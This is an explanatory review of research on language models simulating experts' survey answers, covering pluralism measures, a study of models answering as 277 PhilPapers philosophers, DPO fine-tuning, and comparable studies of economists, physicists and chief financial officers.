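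If the first few components explain more of the variance in a simulation than among real experts, the simulated disagreements run along too few lines. Following the PhilPapers researchers, Shi and Haupt count the components that explain at least 2 percent of the variance. Some components can pass this threshold by chance. If 100 questions were all unrelated, each component would explain about 1 percent of the variance in a very large sample, but with fewer than 300 respondents, some would exceed 2 percent. Researchers also need to check which questions carry the most weight in each component, because a simulation could have the right number of dimensions and still divide the experts over the wrong issues.

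These scores mean little without a comparison. Williams and colleagues estimated the best achievable result by comparing two random halves of the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The two halves' matrices had a correlation of 0.999. For the worst case, they shuffled the human data, which gave about 0. They then tested two versions of a small model on ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives. One version was trained on Reddit posts by members of each group, and the other was given persona prompts. The Reddit version came closer on most single questions, but its matrix had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human one, compared with 0.16 for persona prompts. The Reddit version did slightly better on root-mean-square error, so the ranking is uncertain, but both versions were clearly far from the human pattern. However, these correlations were calculated from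 the average answers of ten groups, which don't show whether the same individuals hold two views together.

A more demanding comparison is with a statistical method that doesn't use a language model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula, which learns from human data how common each answer is and how the answers correlate, then generates artificial respondents with the same properties. It needs real answers to the questions it simulates, so it can't replace a survey nobody has run. But if a language model can't beat it on questions people have already answered, the model adds nothing to the existing data on those measures. The human sample also has to be large enough. With 263 people, *Plausible but Not Valid* estimates that sampling error in the human results limits the highest realistic score on its overall scale to about 0.83 out of 1.

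### Three kinds of pluralism

These measures all assume that a model should reproduce a population's views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) treats this as only one of three possible aims for a model that has to deal with disagreement. The PhilPapers question about eating meat shows how the three aims differ.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It would present the case for eating meat, for eating animal products such as eggs but not meat, and for eating neither. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective, such as that of a utilitarian who cares about animal suffering. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.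 About 48 percent of philosophers say that eating meat is permissible, so a model matched to philosophers would give that answer about 48 percent of the time.

Each aim has its own problems. A model that presents a range of views can make a fringe position look as credible as a well-supported one. Steering a model toward a broadly defined group risks stereotyping that group. To match a population, someone has to choose the population, and the model will then repeat a common view more often than a rare one, even if the common view is harmful.

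Since 2025, researchers have developed tests for all three. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans how well models' responses to 60 questions represented their views. They grouped people by opinion and calculated the share of groups that each response represented well enough. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's written comments into separate claims and checks how many a model covers. Models covered fewer claims when the user revealed a belief.

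Coverage alone would reward a model for inventing positions. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity, the share of the model's positions that real people hold. If philosophers hold five positions and a model lists four, three of them real, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity 3/4. A list of positions can still omit many of the arguments for them. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can represent every group and still leave out most of what those groups know. The researchers asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes and got only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200.

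To evaluate steering, Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing whether the persona brings the model's answers closer to the group's. Suppose 60 percent of specialists in ancient philosophy accept virtue ethics, while a model accepts it 40 percent of the time with no persona and 95 percent of the time with the specialist's persona. The persona moves the model's answers in the right direction, but the error grows from 20 percentage points to 35.

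Most survey simulations aim for distributional pluralism, which the roadmap defines as matching the population on a given prompt. A model could do this on every question and still confuse the two panels on AI consciousness. The definition covers how answers to different questions are related only if the whole questionnaire counts as one prompt and a complete set of answers counts as one response. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this by calculating Jensen-Shannon divergence for combinations of answers as well as for single questions. Between the two panels, the divergence is 0 on each claim and 0.31 on the combinations.

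### Which kind a task with experts requires

A developer who wants to know what a divided profession thinks needs distributional pluralism in this stronger sense, along with a separate check for small minorities. A silicon sample is meant to reproduce the profession's spread of views by steering the model toward one persona at a time. This works only if the model also reproduces disagreement among people with the same profile, such as two ethicists with the same training who disagree about capital punishment.

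A chatbot that explains a debate to the public needs Overton pluralism instead. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if many people accept it or if there is suggestive evidence for it, so a position with very few defenders can qualify on the strength of its arguments. The chatbot should also say roughly how much support each position has, to avoid false balance. Some differences aren't worth preserving, though. Fazelpour and Fleisher are concerned with disagreement relevant to the task, which would rule out an answer that differs only because someone misread the question.

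Steerable pluralism suits a narrower job, such as asking how a Kantian would object to a draft principle. The objection is faithful if it follows from Kantian ethics, regardless of how many Kantians there are.

When a model acts as a judge, it has to choose one answer, and none of the three kinds of pluralism determines how to choose. A developer could follow the majority, protect the minority that objects most strongly, or refuse to decide. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate moral choice that no measure of accuracy can settle. An accurate simulation also wouldn't give the developer permission to speak for the experts.

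## What happened when models answered as 277 philosophers?

Shi and Haupt had seven models answer as 277 philosophers. The models' answers disagreed less than the philosophers' own, and they exaggerated some of the differences between specialists. Some of these results are stronger than others, mainly because most of the human answers are missing.

### The philosophers and their simulated counterparts

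The 277 philosophers all have profiles on PhilPeople, an online directory of the profession. Shi and Haupt collected 5,281 answers to the 100 PhilPapers questions from those profiles, or about 19 per person. North America accounts for 73.8 percent of the sample but only 50.4 percent of the full survey. The mix of specialties is more representative, and the shares of the most common ones are within 8 percentage points of those in the full survey.

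Each persona prompt gave the philosopher's current institution and country, the place and year of their PhD, up to five specialisations and up to eight interests. It didn't mention religion, politics or philosophical tradition.

Three of the models were commercial (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5), and three were small models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B). The seventh was a copy of Llama that Shi and Haupt had trained on philosophers' survey answers. They ran all seven at temperature 0, a setting that removes chance from a model's choice of words so that it always gives its most probable answer.

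The table shows three of the main results. The "strongest link" is the highest correlation between any professional attribute, such as a specialty, and any philosophical position. The last column is the share of the variance that the six largest principal components explain.

| | Variance per question | Strongest link | Six largest components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
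| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
| Llama, trained copy | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |

### Less disagreement on the average question

The philosophers' answers had between 1.4 and 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. The philosophers' variance was 0.062, which means that a typical answer was about 0.25 from the average, or one step on the five-point scale, such as from "lean toward" to "accept". GPT-5.1 had the lowest variance, with a typical distance of about two-thirds of a step, so a more capable model didn't necessarily preserve more disagreement.

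The models lost variety in different ways. Mistral was agnostic in 53.9 percent of its answers, and Qwen leaned toward a position in 54.5 percent. Claude's answers didn't vary on ten questions. One was why the universe seems fine-tuned for life. In the full survey, 32 percent of philosophers called this a brute fact, 22 percent denied that there is any fine-tuning, 17 percent favoured design and 15 percent favoured a multiverse. Llama's answers didn't vary on seven questions, including whether a statue and the lump of clay it is made of are one thing or two. Among real philosophers, 30 percent said one, 42 percent said two, and the rest gave other answers.

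### How much could missing answers explain?

The human table has 27,700 cells (277 people times 100 questions), and 80.9 percent of them are empty, which leaves an average of about 19 answers per person. Shi and Haupt think this is because philosophers skip questions outside their expertise. That may be part of the reason, but everyone who completed the full survey had to work through at least 50 questions, so the low average suggests that many people's profiles show only some of their views.

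This matters because people with firm views may be more likely to give an answer. In the earlier panel of 100 philosophers, 20 accept a claim, 20 reject it and 60 are agnostic, which gives a variance of 0.1. If the agnostics leave the question blank, the variance among the other 40 is 0.25, or 2.5 times as high. A simulation that correctly answered for all 100 would seem to have lost more than half of the disagreement. In principle, selective answering could account for the entire gap between the philosophers and the models.

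The full survey suggests that the real effect is smaller. Adding the volunteers to the random sixth of respondents who had to answer each additional question changed most results by only a few points. Of those assigned the question on first-trimester abortion, 79 percent thought it permissible, compared with 78 percent once volunteers were included. One of the biggest changes was on immortality, which 37 percent of the assigned group said they would choose, compared with 43 percent overall. But volunteering for a longer survey is a weaker form of selection than choosing which views to publish on a profile, so this evidence doesn't settle how large the effect is.

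A fairer comparison would use a simulated answer only where the real philosopher had also answered. Shi and Haupt acknowledge the imbalance in missing data but don't report this comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is more credible, because studies by Pew and by Bisbee and colleagues also found too little variety in simulated surveys of the public, where the human data were far more complete.

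The models' answers have gaps too, and these are harder to explain. Between 30 and 64 percent of their cells are empty. Shi and Haupt attribute this to refusals and to answers their software couldn't read, but they also report that it read every answer from the three commercial models. The gaps may come from how they handled questions with several positions. They kept only one position per question, so a persona's answer of "accept: virtue ethics" might count as missing if they had kept consequentialism.

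If so, the variance on these questions would mostly reflect how strongly people hold the chosen position, and would leave out many who prefer a different one. This could affect both the human and the model figures. It would also make the lack of variation on some questions less striking, since personas who chose another position wouldn't appear in the data. Other researchers can check this using Shi and Haupt's published code. Separate results for questions with only two opposed answers would also help, because an answer on one side can be converted into an answer on the other.

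### Specialists who fit the stereotype

The models sometimes greatly exaggerated how well a philosopher's specialty predicts her views. In the full survey, the strongest link between a specialty and a view is 0.29, between metaphysics and heavyweight realism, the view that questions about what exists have objective answers. In GPT-5.1's answers, the strongest link is 0.93.

The strongest link in the 277 philosophers' answers is 0.57, but chance probably inflates this figure. An average question has only about 53 human answers, and among around 9,000 links, some will be strong by accident. Even so, all seven models exceeded the human figure.

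The models don't exaggerate the strength of the typical link, which averages 0.10 in the human sample and between 0.08 and 0.09 in the models. With 53 answers per question, chance would produce an average of about 0.11, so the human figure is little evidence of real differences between specialists. Shi and Haupt also found that between 13 and 18 percent of the models' links were statistically significant, compared with about 5 percent for humans. But the models gave many more answers, which makes a link of the same strength easier to detect. Particular links that can be checked against the full survey are better evidence.

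In the full survey, 77.8 percent of specialists in philosophy of religion endorsed theism, 60.8 points more than other philosophers. GPT-5.1's answers also linked the specialty to theism, with a correlation of 0.88. Shi and Haupt count this as a match, but only the direction matches, not the strength. About 19 percent of all the philosophers were theists, so specialists in religion must make up about 3 percent of the profession. Out of 1,000 philosophers, roughly 31 would be specialists, 24 of them theists, and 165 of the other 969 would be theists. That gives a correlation of only about 0.27. To reach 0.88 with the same number of specialists, all 31 would have to be theists, along with only about 9 of the others. The 277 profiles may include a larger share of specialists, but a correlation of 0.88 would still mean very few theists outside the specialty, where most theists actually are.

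**Ancient philosophy and Aristotle.** Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, meaning reasoning about what to do. The models exaggerated this real difference, with an average gap of 68.9 points and a significant effect in all seven models. Shi and Haupt say this in their text but also list the effect in a table of those that may be spurious, because the gap in their own sample was only 1.9 points. That sample included fewer than five of these specialists and did not show the 26-point gap, so a small gap in it is weak evidence that an effect is spurious.

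**Philosophy of biology and personal identity.** On the biological view of personal identity, a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. In four models' answers, philosophers of biology were more likely than others to hold this view, by an average of 43 points. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.93 also comes from this link. The gap among the 277 philosophers themselves was 11.4 points, but this is weak evidence because the group again included fewer than five specialists. The full survey is more informative, and Shi and Haupt report no significant effect there. Even if it included only 30 philosophers of biology, chance would rarely move their result by more than about 15 points, so a gap of 43 would be hard to miss, though a modest real difference remains possible.

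The shared word is a likely cause. "Biology" appears in the specialty and "biological" in the name of the view, although the view isn't especially about the science. GPT-5.1 similarly linked specialists in logic to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, with a correlation of 0.89. Only about 12 percent of philosophers in the full survey favoured logicism. But matching words can't explain every strong link. Claude linked philosophy of language to expressivism about morality, with a correlation of 0.79, and GPT-5.1 linked seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophy to a theory of quantum mechanics, with a correlation of 0.70.

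### Did the models divide philosophers along the wrong lines?

Shi and Haupt also conclude that disagreement in the models' answers falls along fewer lines than disagreement among the philosophers, and along different ones. The six largest components explained 22.4 percent of the variance in the philosophers' answers and 28 to 34 percent in the models' answers.

The full survey casts doubt on this conclusion. Its two largest components explain 12.3 and 8.8 percent of the variance, and another four explain at least 2 percent each. Together, the six explain at least 29 percent, which is well above the 22.4 percent for the 277 philosophers and within the range for the models. The two analyses handled missing answers differently, which may explain some of the gap, but 22.4 percent clearly isn't a reliable benchmark for the profession.

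Missing answers are a particular problem here because a correlation between two questions can only use philosophers who answered both. If philosophers skipped questions at random, only about 10 of the 277 would have answered any given pair. With 10 people, two unrelated questions will often have a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction. The actual overlap depends on which questions each philosopher answered, and some pairs will have much more data.

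Noise in the human correlations also weakens the evidence that models correlate the wrong questions. Shi and Haupt compared each model's correlations with the human ones, pair by pair. Claude came closest, with a correlation of 0.156 between the two sets, and the other models scored between 0.04 and 0.09. A separate analysis of theirs gives somewhat lower figures for what appears to be the same measure. These scores are very low, but even a perfect simulation would score below 1 because the human correlations are so noisy. Comparing two random halves of the philosophers would show how high a score is realistic, though with so few answers, the correlations in each half would be even noisier.

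The main line of disagreement in the 277-person sample also differs from the profession's. The sample's largest component combines views on true contradictions, philosophical progress, possible worlds and mind uploading, whereas the full survey's largest component seems to reflect rationalism and realism, especially about morality.

For GPT-4o and Claude, the largest component is mostly about consciousness and the mind. GPT-4o's combines dualism about consciousness, non-physicalism about the mind and doubt that a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. Shi and Haupt take such groupings as a sign that models rely on associations between words instead of coherent philosophical reasoning, but the results are consistent with both. The three views share vocabulary, and a philosopher who thinks the mind isn't physical also has reasons to hold the other two.

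### Which topics were hardest?

Errors were largest in philosophy of religion. Shi and Haupt measured the root-mean-square error between real and simulated answers, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.368 for philosophy of religion and 0.193 for philosophy of science, the field with the smallest errors. The question with the largest error, 0.485, was whether one would choose immortality. Errors were also above 0.4 for questions about the best argument for theism, capitalism versus socialism, and capital punishment.

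Shi and Haupt suggest that models do well where the profession agrees and badly where personal conviction matters more than training. This fits the theism example. About 17 percent of philosophers outside philosophy of religion are theists, and most of their professional profiles don't show it.

But the pattern varies a lot by model. In philosophy of religion, the error was 0.69 for Llama but 0.19 for Claude, which did better there than in philosophy of science. A model that always answered "agnostic" could never have an error above 0.5, so Llama would have done better on religion by giving that answer every time. The ranking of fields is also uncertain, partly because only four of the 100 questions are about religion. If we average the figures that Shi and Haupt give for each model, the error is 0.37 for applied ethics and 0.36 for logic, close to the 0.38 for religion. Their overall ranking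 lists both applied ethics and logic at about 0.27, and they don't explain the difference.

If someone ignored the profiles and gave every philosopher the average human answer to each question, the error would be at most about 0.25 on the average question, given a variance of 0.062. The models' average error, calculated from the overall ranking, is about 0.24. The personas seem to have predicted individual philosophers' views little better than the average answer would have, though finding that average requires surveying real philosophers.

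### Training a model on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt then tried to improve Llama with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that doesn't need a separate model to score answers. They built 3,434 training pairs from the answers of 226 philosophers in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. Each pair contained a philosopher's real answer, which the model was trained to prefer, and the opposite answer. For a philosopher who accepted that there is a priori knowledge, the opposite answer was that she rejected it.

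For each pair, DPO reduces the following quantity:

loss = −log σ( β [ log (π(c) / π₀(c)) − log (π(r) / π₀(r)) ] )

Here c is the chosen answer and r is the rejected one. π is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and π₀ is its probability before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. β controls how far the model has to move from its starting point to fit the data, and Shi and Haupt set it to 0.1.

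The results were mixed:

| | Llama before | Llama after | Human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers, in bits | 0.662 | 0.605 | – |
| Variance per question | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| KL divergence from human correlations | 0.155 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Pair-by-pair match with human correlations | 0.064 | 0.083 | 1 |

Training brought the overall mix of weak and strong correlations much closer to the human one, cutting divergence by 60 percent, but the match for individual pairs of questions barely improved. Strong correlations became about as common as they should be, though training did little to put them between the right questions. Because the human correlations are so noisy, some of what the model came closer to may be noise.

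Meanwhile, the answers became less diverse overall. On 15 questions, every persona now gave the same answer. One of these questions concerned the identity theory of consciousness, which holds that conscious states are identical to brain states, and its entropy fell from 0.69 to 0. On abortion, entropy fell from 1.19 to 0.71. But answers to some questions became much more varied. On whether there is a real distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, entropy rose from 0.53 to 1.42.

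Training also made the model less committal. It gave more agnostic answers, and it replied with a "combination of views" that wasn't among the permitted options 2,312 times, up from 686. This may help explain why its errors fell in philosophy of religion (from 0.69 to 0.32) and applied ethics (from 0.54 to 0.25), because answers near the middle of the scale avoid large errors even if few philosophers are in the middle.

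Shi and Haupt suggest that variety may have been lost because the model fitted its training data too closely, because there was too little data, or because DPO favours a single "correct" answer. There is a good mathematical case for the last explanation. The 2009 data had no details of the philosophers' backgrounds, so the model probably saw opposite answers to the same question, with no way to tell which philosophers would give which. If 60 percent of philosophers chose one answer and 40 percent the other, the average loss is lowest when β times the bracketed term equals log(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the bracketed term has to be about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by nearly 60. A model that started out evenly split would then give the majority answer 98 percent of the time.

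Two passes through a small dataset may not move the model that far, but training pushes it in that direction. In this experiment, the training method failed on one small model. Including the philosophers' profiles in training, or using a higher β, could produce a different result.

### Temperature 0 and thin personas

At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, which can exaggerate both the agreement within a group and the gap between groups. For example, if a model gives an Aristotelian view a probability of 45 percent for most philosophers and 55 percent for specialists in ancient philosophy, and the rest goes to one rival view, random draws would produce a gap of 10 points between the groups. At temperature 0, the gap would be 100 points, and everyone within each group would agree. The amplified effect for ancient philosophers might therefore come partly from this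 setting.

But the temperature setting can't explain why four models assigned the biological view of personal identity to many of the philosophers of biology. In the full survey, 19 percent of philosophers favoured that view, while 44 percent favoured the psychological view, on which survival depends on things like memory and character. Even if philosophers of biology were 11 points more likely to hold the biological view, as in the small sample, the psychological view would probably still be more common among them. An accurate model at temperature 0 should therefore assign the psychological view to specialists and non-specialists alike.

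A higher temperature might not restore much disagreement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model gave a single answer in over 94 percent of calls, even for distributions it could describe correctly. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) tested how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even". The model's answers were highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2 because it put nearly all its probability on one response. Neither study used philosopher personas, and Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work.

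A more basic limitation is that the personas are built from professional profiles, which reveal little about a person's views. The strongest correlation between an attribute and a position in the full survey was 0.29, which means that the attribute accounts for only about 8 percent of the variance in that position. Even a model with perfect information about the profession would have to give many similar profiles the same most probable answer, so its answers would vary too little. A developer who builds a silicon sample from profiles like these, with this setting, should therefore expect to lose some of the disagreements among philosophers, but the study doesn't show that models lack information about them.

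The lack of detail in the personas is a weaker explanation for the specialist effects, because having so little information is a reason for caution in predicting how much specialists differ from their colleagues.

### Other versions and newer models

The figures above come from a 2026 draft in which Shi and Haupt wrote that the collapse was "driven in part by specialist effects". In the abstract of the version they released in April, they wrote "associated in part with" instead. The weaker wording is better supported because they never removed the specialties from the prompts to see whether the variance recovered. And a larger gap between specialists and everyone else increases the overall variance if nothing else changes. Stereotyping can explain why simulated specialists agree with one another, but not why the sample as a whole varies too little.

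On their project page, Shi and Haupt give a variance of 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models. The human variance is therefore 1.8 to 3.6 times the models', a larger gap than in the draft. For questions with several positions, this analysis keeps the one with the most responses, while the draft keeps the one with the highest variance. That change alone shouldn't have raised the human figure, because if the draft had picked the position on which the philosophers varied most, no other choice could give a higher variance for the same answers. Something else about the data or the calculation must also differ. The models vary less than the philosophers in both versions, but the exact ratio depends on choices that Shi and Haupt haven't fully explained.

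All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. The closest evidence on newer models concerns public opinion. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reports that when recent frontier models simulate survey respondents, they estimate averages moderately well but still understate how much opinions vary and distort the patterns behind them.

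David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the PhilPapers questions to a range of models without asking them to play anyone. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. They tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, while 48 percent of philosophers in the full survey considered eating meat permissible. This suggests where a persona's answer may end up when the profile gives the model little information, though it doesn't test simulated experts, since the models weren't asked to reproduce anyone else's disagreements.

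## Do models do better with economists, scientists and other experts?

Models are only partly better at standing in for experts than for the public. With economists and physicists, as with the public, models get fairly close to typical opinion but leave out much of the disagreement. In a study of chief financial officers, the model reproduced most of the disagreement, but only when it could see each person's earlier answers to the same question.

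The studies test three things. Some ask a model for its own view and compare it with what most experts think. Some have the model answer as one particular expert, and others have it answer as a whole group of experts. A model that does well on one test may not do well on the others, since it can give a profession's most common answer every time and still represent none of the members who disagree.

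### The model's own view

The Kent A. Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, regularly asks leading academic economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 answers from 179 economists to 885 of these statements, given between 2011 and 2026. They then put the statements to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked for one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each model answered each statement once, at temperature 0, so the study tests each model's own judgment rather than a simulated panel.

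Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the economists' most common answer most often, 64.6 percent of the time, and Grok 4.1 least often, at 45.2 percent. Most of the misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was within one step of the most common answer on 96.6 percent of the statements.

The economists gave their panel's most common answer only 52.4 percent of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models gave it more often, so they were closer to mainstream opinion than the average panel member. That is useful to someone who wants to know the mainstream view, but a high score on this test is no evidence that a model can represent dissent, because the test measures agreement with the most common answer.

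The models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1 percent of cases, compared with 13.1 percent for economists. The real gap is slightly larger, because economists could decline to give an opinion and the models couldn't, and 16 percent of the economists who gave one strongly agreed. But the models chose "strongly disagree" nearly as often as the economists did, so they weren't avoiding strong answers in general.

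Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models' reasoning was more decided than their answers. They compared the wording of each model's explanation with five sample justifications, one for each possible answer, and converted the similarities into probabilities. "Strongly agree" got 22.3 percent of the weight, but this is weak evidence for their suspicion. The five answers got between 13.9 and 24.2 percent each, and a measure that couldn't distinguish them would give each one 20 percent. The measure also matched the economists' most common answer at most 38.3 percent of the time, much less often than the models' actual choices did.

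All 15 models were less likely to match an economist who reported high confidence. Gürdal and Torul think this is because confident economists often hold minority views. A simpler explanation is that confident economists are more likely to choose "strongly agree", and the study counts it as a mismatch when the model only chooses "agree".

### Asking several models is not like asking several experts

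In Gürdal and Torul's data, two models gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for two economists. A developer would probably add little range of opinion by asking models from different companies, because they agreed almost as often (69.2 percent) as models from the same company (70.8 percent).

Some of this agreement is because the models used fewer of the five answers. If two economists answered at random, in proportion to how often economists choose each answer, they would agree about 28 percent of the time. The same calculation for two models gives about 44 percent. But this probably explains only part of the agreement, because the correlation between two models' answers was also much higher, at 0.65 compared with 0.37 for two economists.

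David Freeborn's test with the PhilPapers questions suggests the same thing. He was surprised that models agreed so often, because Claude and Grok have very different public images. According to Northeastern University, their answers also tended to resemble those of Bayesian rationalists, who stress reasoning with probabilities, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. The university gives no figures, so it is hard to say how strong either effect was. Still, a developer who polled five models and found them unanimous could mistake a shared leaning for expert consensus.

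The models' leanings in economics were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour free markets, 3.8 points more often than it matched economists outside the leading schools. For economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, the difference was 1.9 points. All 15 models matched American economists more often than European ones.

Models can disagree sharply when told whose views to give. Gürdal and Torul also had Claude answer as three well-known economists, including John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution and Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley. The simulated Cochrane and Saez were at least three steps apart on 24 percent of the statements. The researchers used these personas as reference points for placing the 15 models, not to predict the economists' views, so the result doesn't show whether the real Cochrane and Saez are that far apart.

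### One expert at a time

In an early attempt to imitate a particular expert, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collected four of the model's answers to each, and had 425 people try to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on his work succeeded 51 percent of the time, and people with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, notes that the experts did worse than anticipated.

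The Dennett experiment tested whether the answers sounded like him. A reader could mistake an answer for Dennett's even if it expressed a view he would have rejected. He had also published far more than most philosophers, so the model had unusually good material to learn from.

More recent studies compare a model's judgments with those of the expert it is imitating. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could predict the exact scores that nine technology experts had given business proposals on six criteria, such as technical validity and innovativeness. With no information about the expert, the model was right between 2 and 34 percent of the time, depending on the expert. The researchers then tried three ways of adapting it: putting examples of the expert's scores in the prompt, training the model on them, and editing the model directly. The best result for each expert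 ranged from 23 to 46 percent.

When the researchers added the experts' own scoring criteria to the information they used for editing, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, in one case from 32 to 18 percent.

However, the experts weren't very consistent either. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores were the same, and the rest moved by one point. A model that matches an expert 38 percent of the time may therefore predict her scores about as well as her own earlier scores do. This comparison is rough because the reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores.

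### Simulating a disagreement between two experts

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could reproduce both a disagreement and its resolution. Two education experts had labelled 825 messages from online tutors according to what the tutor was doing, such as giving a hint or praising the student. They disagreed on 336, then talked until they reached a consensus. The researchers made a persona for each expert from her PhD thesis and had GPT-4o play each persona and label the same messages. The two personas disagreed on only 110 messages, about a third as many as the real experts.

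In a separate test on the experts' real disagreements, two copies of GPT-4o debated each of the 336 messages for up to ten rounds, starting from the experts' original labels. They reached the experts' consensus 52.1 percent of the time without personas and 47.6 percent with them. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, tossing a coin would match their consensus half the time. The debates may have done slightly better than a coin, because the experts could also have settled on a third label and the researchers counted undecided debates as wrong. Even so, the simulated debates did not predict the outcomes of the real discussions well.

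The choice of model also affected the labels more than the choice of expert. He and colleagues had four models label the messages, both with each expert's persona and with no persona. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 between different personas on the same model, compared with about 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same persona. A PhD thesis may not reveal much about how someone labels tutoring messages, so a better persona might have had more effect.

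Variety among models doesn't necessarily make them better stand-ins for experts. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, six security specialists gave widely differing answers to a survey. Models answering as those specialists rarely resembled one another, and in most cases the measured similarity between a model and the specialists was zero. The models' disagreement looked more like noise than like the specialists' own differences.

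### A whole profession

The most favourable study of a simulated population concerns scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things we can't see. Its main rival, instrumentalism, treats theories as tools for prediction. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 then answered as each person, using a persona that included a physicist's field, experience and kind of research, or a philosopher's position in the debate.

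The simulated averages were close to the real ones, differing by an average of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers of science across the 30 statements. Two later models, GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano, did about as well with the physicists. It is a little surprising that the philosophers' averages weren't closer, since the model already had information on which position each philosopher favoured.

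Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also compared the spread of answers, which the simulation matched much less well. The standard deviation was larger among real people than in the simulation, by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. Real answers were spread across the whole scale or piled up near one end, while simulated answers clustered around a middle value.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that the two populations' views were very similar, partly because the ranges within one standard deviation of each average overlapped on every statement. This test is easy to pass when people disagree a lot. If real physicists averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 30, a simulation in which everyone answered 70 would pass, even though it contained no disagreement.

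They also found that the simulated people held more coherent views, meaning that their answers to the realist and instrumentalist statements fitted together better. But someone who answers 50 to every statement gets the highest possible coherence score on this measure, so some of the apparent coherence may come from the model's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

### When the model can see past answers

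*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) used much more information about each person. Every quarter, Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks ask chief financial officers to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-5.4 predict 6,075 of these ratings from 2002 to 2025. For each rating, the model answered as the person who gave it. It had details of their company and could search the web, but was told to ignore anything published after the survey date. If the person had taken the survey before, the prompt also included up to 12 of their earlier ratings. Individual ratings have never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

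Within a typical quarter, the standard deviation of the simulated ratings was 75 percent of the real one. The average hides a huge difference between two groups:

| | Simulated spread as a share of real spread |
|---|---|
| People whose earlier ratings were in the prompt | 90% |
| People taking the survey for the first time | 26% |

These figures are for standard deviations, so they look better than the variance figures in the study of 277 philosophers. Squaring them gives about 81 percent of the real variance for people with a history and 7 percent for first-time respondents. The model was given each first-time respondent's name, job, company, industry and location, but still gave nearly all of them similar ratings.

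Past answers helped partly because the prompt told the model to rely on them heavily. A model could preserve most of the spread by repeating what each person said last time. The model in the study did somewhat better, since its predictions were still related to people's current ratings after Graham and colleagues accounted for their previous ones. But this method requires people to have already answered the same question. A developer with a new question about AI ethics would have to rely on philosophers' answers to other questions, and the study doesn't test whether that works.

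The simulated executives' ratings also rose and fell together too much. Their average varied more from quarter to quarter than the real average did, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points compared with 6.7. The simulated executives may all have reacted to economic news in the same way.

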